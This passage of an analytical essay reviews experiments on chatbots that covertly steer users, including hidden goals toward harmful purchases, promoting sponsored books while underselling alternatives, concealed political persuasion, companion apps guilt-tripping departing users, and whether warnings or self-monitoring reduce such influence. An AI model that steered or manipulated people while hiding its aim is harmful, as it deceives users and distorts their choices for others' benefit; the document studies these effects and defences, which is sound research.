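| Hidden intention | Yes | No | Who gave it instructions, and why |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons | Yes | No | Whether it would have argued for the charge whatever the facts |
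| Trickery, by the source's own standards | Only if the company thinks the argument misleading | No | What the company believes |
| Trickery, by objective standards | Only if the omission distorts her view | Yes, on a simple reading | The facts about the charge |
| Pressure | No | No | Whether disagreeing would cost her anything |

The company has to justify omitting facts that would hurt its sales, even though every speaker has to leave something out. It could reply that selecting evidence therefore cannot be manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of framing with an example. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

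The second case is harder to apply to AI because it is unclear whether a chatbot can be sincere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers the objection that an AI cannot manipulate because it has no intentions. One reply is that the designer's intention can count as the system's, though this becomes complicated when a system acts independently of its designer. Another is to use the test from negligence law of whether someone could have foreseen the harm. By that standard, a company might be responsible for the false claim about asthma even though nobody wanted the chatbot to make it.

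In both cases, the woman hears a plausible argument and finds it convincing. She cannot tell from her own thoughts whether she was manipulated. Two chatbots could have word-for-word the same conversation with her, one set up by a charity to explain whichever policy the evidence favoured and the other set up by the camera company to sell the charge. If manipulation depends on a hidden intention, only the company's chatbot would have manipulated her, but she would feel the same after either conversation.

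Real conversations would usually differ. A chatbot that argues for the congestion charge whatever the facts may dismiss her objections or never mention a drawback, and she can look for such signs. But these signs are in what the chatbot writes, and she has to know something about congestion charges to notice what is missing.

Pressure is the main exception, because people generally feel it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user in 1,200 conversations on six apps. In 37 percent of cases, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity in the chat after the goodbye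 by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

The same tactics made people more likely to see the chatbot as manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment, so they did not show that the people who saw it as manipulative were the ones who stayed. But the role of anger suggests that some people stayed even though they disliked what the chatbot was doing.

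### Chatbots with harmful goals

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots that would count as manipulative on most of these accounts. Each of the 233 participants worked through three hypothetical problems. About half were given purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and the rest were given emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a cheap device whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget, and a harmful response to the conflict was to blame oneself.

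Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The first version had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus tactics |
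|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned suspicion unprompted | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional difficulties** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
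| Found the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned suspicion unprompted | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

For purchases, the abstract and the table give different rates of harmful shifts. The abstract gives 35.8 percent with the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent with the hidden goal alone. The table's figures are probably right, because they match the results section and add up to 100 percent with the shares of people who shifted to the good option or did not change.

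The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of problem. Adding the list of tactics did not clearly change the rate. Sabour and colleagues also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, so not everyone with a harmful shift ended up worse off. Their significance tests treat each participant's three answers as independent, which overstates the precision. But even if the three answers are counted as one, the difference between the neutral chatbot and the one with a hidden goal is too large to attribute to chance.

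Sabour and colleagues conclude from the high helpfulness figures that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. These figures are weak evidence of unawareness, as are the likeability ratings in the experiment on moral judgements. For purchases, significantly fewer people found the chatbot with the list of tactics helpful than the neutral one.

The comments about suspicion are better evidence. The researchers counted how many participants mentioned the chatbot having an ulterior motive when answering an open question about their overall impressions. They didn't ask about this directly, so the percentages are minimums, because some people may have had suspicions they didn't write down. The 28.9 percent is also only 11 of 38 people, so the difference between that and 13.2 percent could be due to chance.

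When people voiced suspicion, they were usually right. Among those who discussed purchases, 16 of the 76 who had a steering chatbot voiced suspicion, compared with none of the 40 who had the neutral one. Among those who discussed emotional difficulties, 7 of 78 and 1 of 39 did. Suspicion of the steering chatbot was more common in the purchase conversations, perhaps because people expect a sales pitch when they shop but not when they ask how to deal with a friend.

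### Steering towards sponsored books

The participants in that experiment had nothing at stake. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice with a small real reward. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

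Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest, in four groups, talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In the first group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the second, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group used the same persuading chatbot but got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. In the fourth, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

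| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias or steering | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Persuading chatbot, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

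Compared with the search page, the persuading chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Most of them did not report any bias. The last column covers only those who did and who then named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured. With the persuading chatbot, four-fifths of those books were sponsored. The main failure was therefore in noticing the steering, since people who noticed it could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

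But about 11 percent of people reported bias even when the descriptions were neutral, and the books they named on the search page were sponsored only slightly more often than chance would predict. Many of these reports must have been guesses. If the same share of people would have guessed with the persuading chatbot, only about 12 percent noticed something because of its persuasion. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the figure is 4 percent, which could be due to chance.

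The results with labels suggest that the question failed to detect some participants' awareness of the promotion. Researchers had told these participants that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the labels showed which ones, yet 60 percent reported no bias or steering. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot said. Some may also have understood the connection but not counted open promotion as bias. If so, their "no" was partly a judgement that the promotion was acceptable.

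The chatbots' methods resemble the true argument with a hidden motive. In the persuading condition without labels, false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, but claims that could not be checked against the catalogue were 43 points more common. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or gave them flat, brief descriptions. The models chose these methods themselves, so this association does not prove that underselling the other books caused shoppers to choose the sponsored ones. Underselling would have been hard to detect, though, because a shopper would have had to notice that a book she had never read deserved a better description.

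After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and only 36 percent kept it. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the group with the persuading chatbot and no labels, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book the first time. Most of them kept it again, and 26 took the dollar.

Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, which seems too strong given that nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that sells for about $3 to $10. Some who kept a book had picked one that was not sponsored, so the news gave them less reason to reconsider. And because sponsorship was random, a sponsored book was likely to suit the reader about as well as the others on offer, so someone could resent the steering and still sensibly keep the book.

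### Noticing steering and judging fairness

Both experiments measured whether people noticed that a chatbot was steering them. A person who notices this still has to decide whether the steering is fair. A librarian may push a novel enthusiastically because she thinks a reader will love it. The reader would be right to say that the librarian steered her, but the librarian has not manipulated her.

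Salvi and colleagues' persuading chatbots all promoted books randomly designated as sponsored. The study did not include an equally persuasive chatbot that recommended the books best suited to each person, so the results cannot show whether the 22 percent who reported bias had recognised a hidden commercial motive or only a hard sell. Their reports would carry some information about fairness if, say, only 10 percent of people reported bias in the chatbot with suitable recommendations, but none if 22 percent did.

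The neutral chatbot in Sabour and colleagues' experiment comes closer to honest persuasion, because it gave honest help and some people moved to the good option after talking with it. But it wasn't instructed to argue for that option. Participants who suspected the other chatbots may have been reacting to how hard those chatbots pushed, so one that pushed just as hard for the good option might have aroused the same suspicion.

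A direct test would compare two chatbots, adjusted beforehand so that people follow their recommendations equally often. One would recommend the book that best matched the reader's tastes and mention its drawbacks. The other would promote a sponsored book and play down the alternatives. Researchers would ask participants whether the chatbot had steered them and, separately, whether it had done so in their interest. The researchers would also have to decide in advance what made the second chatbot unfair, since the accounts of manipulation differ on that.

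Participants could tell the chatbots apart only if the hidden motive left some trace in the conversation, such as a book the chatbot dismissed without giving a reason. The experiment would therefore measure how visible such traces are with a particular model and topic. People who did well might do much worse with a chatbot that left fewer traces, even though they were just as able to examine their own thoughts.

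### Covert argument in everyday use

In these experiments, people had to discuss the subject on which the chatbot was meant to influence them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. Its main experiment involved 3,160 American voters who had already used a general-purpose chatbot built by the researchers for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot was instructed to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, when a conversation offered an opening. The others used the same chatbot without this instruction, and some of them had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

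The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, an estimate only just distinguishable from zero, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support, respectively.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants in the covert group never encountered it. But even among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity does not explain everything. A sentence or two in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

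Covert persuasion worked better when people did discuss the subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid the same participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which about 0.10 remained three weeks later. The eight-week result is therefore reassuring about a chatbot that slips political remarks into everyday conversations, but less so about one that people consult on a subject where it is biased.

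During the eight weeks, participants in the covert group agreed more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations. The open conversation raised the same rating by 1.55 standard deviations compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Participants in the covert group were also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but they did not trust it less. They had known from the start that they might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more watchful than ordinary users.

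In this experiment and in the one with books, the less noticeable persuasion was also less effective. The covert argument changed views about a tenth as much as the open conversation did, and increased people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them about a twelfth as much. In the book experiment, compared with a chatbot that described everything neutrally, the persuading chatbot raised sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and reports of bias by 12, while the one that hid its intent raised them by 14 and 4. These ratios are rough, because the smaller effects are imprecise and the two political chatbots differed in how much they said as well as in how openly they said it. The ratios also describe groups, so they cannot show whether the people who were persuaded were the ones who noticed.

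Participants' ratings of bias are another reason to doubt that people can recognise manipulation by how a conversation feels. Arguing openly raised the chatbot's bias rating by 1.28 standard deviations, while arguing covertly raised it by 0.12. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, since the first concerned a single chat and the second concerned weeks of conversations mostly about other things. But if manipulation means hiding one's intention, the covert chatbot was the manipulative one, and anyone who relied on an impression of bias would have been much more suspicious of the open one.

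## Whether warnings and awareness reduce the influence

In the experiment on universal basic income, participants readily recognised the open attempt to persuade them, yet it changed their views far more than the covert one did. An open argument can be a good one, so noticing it gives people no general reason to reject it. But awareness alone is not enough for someone who wants to get rid of an influence.

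### From noticing an influence to removing it

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed research on unwanted influences on judgement in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994). They wrote that to correct for such an influence, a person must be aware of it, be motivated to correct for it, know in which direction and how far it shifted their judgement, and be able to adjust by that amount.

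The size is the hardest part for the woman who discussed the congestion charge. If she corrects by subtracting the change she feels, then

remaining influence = actual change − felt change

which is the awareness gap with its sign reversed. Suppose the chatbot caused her whole rise from 50 to 61. If she thinks it moved her by 3 points, she goes back to 58 and keeps 8 points of its influence. If she thinks it moved her by 15, she ends up at 46, below where she started. The last condition, the ability to adjust, can fail too. She can drag the slider back to 50, but she can't decide to stop believing that the charge would make buses faster.

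Asking people to correct for an influence can make them overcorrect. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) had people read a message from a likeable or a dislikeable speaker and asked some of them not to let their feelings about the speaker affect their opinion. Among people who gave the message little thought, the likeable speaker was more persuasive without the request, and the request removed this advantage. People who thought carefully were not swayed by the speaker without the request, but with it they overcorrected, and the dislikeable speaker became more persuasive.

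In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn over their lives how persuaders work. When they recognise an attempt to influence them, they combine this knowledge with what they know about the topic and the persuader. A shopper who realises that a compliment is a sales technique will interpret it differently, but she may still buy the coat because it suits her. Whether she resists the message depends on what she wants. Similarly, *Sensed but Not Told* notes that disclosures often change what people think of AI-generated content more readily than what they choose or share.

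Wilson and Brekke's conditions apply most directly to someone who has already been influenced. A person who is warned beforehand can also prevent some of the influence by looking for flaws as she reads. Most experiments with chatbots give the warning first, so if warned participants change their beliefs less, it may be more because they resisted the influence than because they corrected for it afterward.

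### Disclosing the chatbot's aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested whether it matters if people learn what an AI is trying to do as well as that they are talking to one. They ran the experiment in late July 2026, just before a European Union rule took effect that requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, and rated it again. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign and instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

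One group saw no label. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about participants' groups, so it could not adapt to them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The AI label did not reduce the effect, probably because participants already knew what it disclosed. In the unlabelled group, 98 percent knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent remembered seeing a label although none had been shown.

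People who had read the intent disclosure argued back more than those who saw only the AI label. They agreed more strongly that they had looked for flaws and thought of counterarguments, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale. In the chat, 15.5 percent of them used a phrase such as "not convinced", compared with 7.5 percent of the label-only group. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.62 points, that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them, and rated it 5 points colder out of 100, but they were not clearly angrier. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, so the higher manipulation ratings came from what people knew about it.

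The disclosure combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used one model with one style of persuasion, and chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive. They measured counterarguing after the final attitude rating, so they could not establish that counterarguing caused the smaller shift. They also estimate that the disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 issues, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because each issue had only about eight people per group and the statistical model pulls the separate estimates towards the overall average.

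Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference of about 6.8 points between the groups is trustworthy. The claim that disclosure halved the effect is less exact. No group discussed an unrelated topic, so we don't know how much change would have appeared without persuasion. If 2 of the 12.6 points would have appeared anyway, disclosure removed 6.8 of the remaining 10.6, or nearly two-thirds.

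A much more general warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Warnings reduced the average shift by 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. The reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, so people who weren't warned shifted less than in the British experiment.

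In the second experiment, another group was also told which position their chatbot would argue for. This fuller warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points, only slightly more than the general warning did. Knowing the direction of an influence is one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting it, but telling people the direction may have added little because they can usually tell which position a chatbot is arguing for once it starts. The comparison between the two warnings is imprecise and could have missed a difference of up to about 3 points.

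### A warning before a conversation about conspiracy theories

The same kind of information made less difference when people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 Americans described such a theory and their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In most versions of the experiment, GPT-4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. Average confidence fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, and by 9.1 points among 132 people who had read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was false.

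The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning. The effect in the warned group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 points smaller than the standard one to 2.5 points larger. Still, Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97 percent that the warned group kept at least half of the standard effect, so a halving like the one in the British experiment is unlikely.

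The warning was also weak, because the same instructions asked participants to remember that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". People who read the British disclosure had no reason to think that. Another group's instructions described the exchange as a debate in which each side would try to persuade the other. This group changed their beliefs by 11.9 points, but they too read that the AI was neutral.

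What the AI wrote mattered far more than how the researchers introduced it. Confidence fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, but by 11.6 points when it was instructed to inform rather than persuade. Someone who knows that an AI is trying to change her mind about the moon landings can still find its explanation of the flag convincing.

Costello and colleagues also checked whether the order of their questions had produced the effect. In the standard version, people wrote out their evidence just before the first rating, which might have raised or lowered that rating. Another 137 people gave the rating first, and their confidence fell by 10.3 points, much the same as in the standard version. But they still rated their belief before the conversation, so this does not test whether giving a number affects what people later remember. In a second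 experiment, confidence fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic, so regression to the mean explains little of the change.

### Telling people that the chatbot is politically biased

A warning can also cast doubt on the source without mentioning persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to make up evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' position.

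Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A second group also read about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A third group read only that AI systems may still have biases despite their designers' efforts, and a control group read nothing.

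On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one. The longer warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent relative to the control group. The general note about bias had no detectable effect. In the control group, 34 percent gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the photograph.

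People who received the longer warning wrote more and argued more. They did not become noticeably more dismissive, so they were not simply ignoring a source they distrusted. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning made them defend their party's side. If so, people can engage more with an argument while judging it less fairly. The chatbot had the same instructions and argued for the same conclusions in every group, and the photograph of Altman gave people no evidence about rent control.

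### Training people and warning writers

Researchers can teach people how chatbots work instead of warning them about a particular one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between replies to earn a reward, roughly following the stages of a real model's training. Some examples concern persuasion, including emotional appeals and personalised messages.

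After playing the game or watching a video on the history of AI, 274 people each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money from them without stating a purpose, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" ones. No real money changed hands. Across all three chatbots, the players had 42 percent lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted than the people who watched the video. If half the video group had complied, about 37 percent of the players would have. The result was only just statistically significant.

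Fan and colleagues could not find out why the game worked. It raised people's ratings of their own understanding of AI, but those ratings did not predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the game and the video. Like the other experiments, this one measured the effect straight after the training, so it does not show how long the effect lasts.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which disclaimers had no effect on people who used AI to write. In the main study, AI-written paragraphs made writers' political opinions seem more extreme to readers than the writers' own paragraphs did. Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet most preferred the AI's version. The researchers then asked 669 new writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected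 their opinion, and to choose between it and a paragraph they had written themselves.

Some writers had to acknowledge a disclaimer before editing the AI paragraphs and again before choosing which version they preferred. Depending on the group, the disclaimer described distortions writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, distortions they tend to welcome, such as seeming clearer, or both. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 58 percent of cases. None of the disclaimers detectably changed either figure.

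The experiment measured how people present their views, so it does not show whether the AI changed what they believed. But it illustrates how people can fail to correct for an influence even when they know it is possible. A writer who reads that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme does not learn whether it has done so in the paragraph in front of her, or by how much, and she cannot see the paragraph as a reader would. She also may not want to correct it. In a later study by Röttger and colleagues, a system that selected less distorting drafts cut the exaggeration of people's positions by 55 percent, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. The less distorting drafts also made the writers seem less clear and confident.

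### Why some warnings work

The experiments differ in topic, model and measure, so their percentages can't be used to rank them. But what participants learned partly explains the results.

| Study | What participants learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | They would be talking to an AI | No detectable change |
| Same study | The AI's aim, method and instruction to hide its aim | Shift about half as large |
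| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and present one side | Shift about half as large |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI would try to change their mind, but was neutral | No detectable change |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts | No detectable change |
| Same study | The AI leaned towards the opposing party | Shift 23 to 28 percent smaller |
| Röttger and colleagues | AI may change how their opinion comes across | No detectable change in editing or preference |

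The warnings that worked gave people a reason to think that the AI was not on their side. A general warning that AI can have motives had an effect, but a general admission that AI can be biased did not. Both were short and neither specified which way the AI might sway people, but people usually forgive an honest mistake more easily than a hidden purpose. A disclosure can also only change people's response if it tells them something new, and a chatbot that rebuts a conspiracy theory makes its aim obvious within a message or two.

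The conspiracy experiment also suggests that warnings about a source have less effect when people can judge the content without trusting the source. People who doubt a chatbot's motives have good reason to discount its choice of evidence and its enthusiasm, but less reason to discount a fact they can check or an explanation they can follow. Whether a policy is a good idea depends more on which considerations someone brings up, which may be why knowing the chatbot's purpose made more difference in conversations about policy. Costello and colleagues did not give the same warning before those conversations, so the difference in wording could also explain the contrast.

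Warnings also failed in the earlier experiment with biased writing assistants, possibly because the participants were trying to finish a text, and the suggestions they accepted became part of their own argument. A warned reader, by contrast, can direct suspicion at someone else's argument. Researchers could test this explanation by giving people the same arguments and the same warning, either in a conversation or as suggestions while they write.

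Even a suspicious reader may not know what to look for. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, developed an interface that labels manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies and explains what hidden incentive they might serve. One person who tried an early version had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". In an experiment with 488 people whose chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, those with the interface moved 78 percent less towards that goal. The interface pointed out the tactics as people read them, so they did not have to apply a general warning themselves. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment also appeared during the conversation, but they marked the product without explaining how the chatbot was selling it.

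Warnings may reduce influence without making people better at spotting it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in things they had not asked for. People followed its slanted recommendations 72 percent of the time without help and 54 percent of the time with real-time warnings. Yet the warned participants did not report more awareness of the manipulation, and 80 percent of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in awareness. Alternatively, the warnings may have made people hesitate without teaching them to recognise manipulation.

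### Better judgement or indiscriminate resistance

A smaller shift is not always an improvement. Suppose the woman thinks the congestion charge is equally likely to help or harm the city. A balanced chatbot would recommend the charge 80 percent of the time if it would help and 40 percent if it would harm. Its recommendation should raise her confidence that the charge would help from 50 to 67 percent, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) is about 0.67. A chatbot instructed to promote the charge recommends it either way, so its recommendation should leave her at 50 percent.

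Someone who learns of such instructions is right to be less persuaded, though they should still take into account any facts they can verify. Some of the reduction in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may therefore reflect good judgement. But policy questions have no agreed answers, so there is no way to check whether a movement of 6.3 points was too large or too small.

If one accepts the consensus among economists as a benchmark for accuracy, the partisan warning in the experiment on economic misconceptions made people's views less accurate. In the other experiment, the tactic labels were beneficial because the chatbot's goal was harmful. Neither experiment included both a trustworthy and an untrustworthy chatbot, so either kind of warning might have reduced persuasion regardless of what the chatbot was arguing for.

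Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general, and they take this as a sign that its effect was somewhat targeted. This is weak evidence of discernment, because people can trust AI to fix a spreadsheet and still reject everything it tells them about politics, including true claims.

Fan and colleagues included both honest and malicious requests, and the game reduced compliance with both. They see hints of discernment in two further results. Among those who paid, players gave more than the control group to the charity and less to the chatbot that asked for money for nothing. But this leaves out everyone who refused, and the comparison for that chatbot probably rests on about a dozen payers per group or fewer. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, which Fan and colleagues count as recognising ethical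 persuasion. But by their own analysis, 23 percent of the hotel chatbot's sentences used tactics they class as information bias, compared with 9 percent for the malicious one.

Research on misinformation gives some reason to think warnings can help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their ability to tell reliable from unreliable content, without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which people learned to identify emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this work used posts and headlines rather than interactive conversations.

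A better test would cross the warning with the quality of the argument. On questions with a known answer, one chatbot would make a sound case for the truth and another a misleading case for a falsehood. The researchers would adjust the two beforehand so that they were equally persuasive without a warning. The average shifts, in points, might then look like this:

| | Sound argument | Misleading argument |
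|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 | 12 |
| Warning that causes indiscriminate resistance | 6 | 6 |
| Warning that improves judgement | 11 | 3 |

It is important to match the chatbots on how persuasive they are without a warning. If the sound argument moved people by 12 points and the misleading one by 8, a warning that halved both effects would shrink the difference from 4 points to 2. People would seem to have become worse at telling the arguments apart, although they had discounted both by the same proportion.

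Researchers could also warn some people only after the conversation, when they can no longer argue back but can still correct their views. These participants would rate the policy, read the warning and rate the policy again, while a comparison group would read an irrelevant notice instead. Both groups would also estimate what they would think if they hadn't had the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people whether the chatbot had tried to influence them, but not how much they thought it had changed their views. If a late warning lowered ratings while these estimates stayed as inaccurate as before, people would be guessing how much to correct, and some would be overcorrecting.

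## Whether self-monitoring could work as a defence

Most people who talk with a chatbot get no warning that it may be steering them. Without a warning, the woman who discussed the congestion charge would have to protect herself, using one of three policies. She could move her view back by as much as she feels it has shifted, so by 3 points if she feels 3 points keener on the charge. She could trust the conversation unless something feels wrong, and stop if it does. Or she could refuse to let any argument from this chatbot change her mind.

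When a user discounts what a chatbot says or stops the conversation, she relies on introspection, because she is acting on a feeling about her own mind or about the conversation. Refusing to engage requires only a judgement about the source, which she can base on who runs the chatbot, who pays for it or how it has behaved before.

### Refusing to be argued into things

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defended a limited form of refusal in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that too few people have the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but decided that for most people this skill would be a disaster, because anyone cleverer or better prepared could talk them into anything.

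His example is pseudohistory. In the version he reposted in 2019, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when he was young and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, until the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He got out of this cycle mainly by reading other fringe authors. Each seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, the story of Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should side with the professors of archaeology, however good the arguments against them sounded.

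Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule, which can be written as

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of so convincing an argument if the conclusion is true ÷ chance if it is false)

If a chatbot's arguments are equally convincing whether its conclusions are true or false, the listener should keep her earlier view. In practice, its arguments may be a little more convincing when the conclusion is true. Suppose they sound convincing to her 90 percent of the time when the conclusion is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. The ratio is then 1.5, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50 to 60 percent. If she doesn't change her view at all, she ignores a small amount of information.

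Alexander accepts that the policy also makes people miss true arguments. To someone raised among believers in astrology, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds like a strange idea a smooth talker might push. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or fall for quack medicine, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. He applies the policy himself only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

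How much the missed truths matter depends on the source and the stakes. Suppose a chatbot gives the woman 100 arguments that she finds convincing, and 80 of them have true conclusions. If she refuses them all, she avoids 20 errors and misses 80 truths, which is worthwhile only if the average error harms her more than four times as much as the average missed truth. That could easily be so if the chatbot is urging her to send money to a stranger, but it's unlikely if she is asking about history out of interest. The people whom an AI talked out of conspiracy theories with evidence would have kept those theories under this policy.

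Refusing is also harder than deciding to refuse. Once the woman understands why the charge would make buses faster, she may be unable to disregard that reason, so the surest way to refuse is to avoid the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* could not test this, because every participant had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot. Participants who had read the chatbot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had seen no label, 3.4 on average compared with 3.0, and the chatbot still changed their views.

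### The case against relying on introspection

The argument that discounting and stopping will not protect people has four premises:

1. They need a feeling that differs between good and bad influence.
2. That feeling is weak or absent.
3. To correct their view, people also need to know how far it shifted.
4. A persuader can be selected for not arousing suspicion.

The woman wants to undo bad influence and keep good influence, so the two have to feel different to her. If the chatbot's argument about buses was sound, going back 3 points makes her view worse. Discounting every change she feels would remove the good influence along with the bad.

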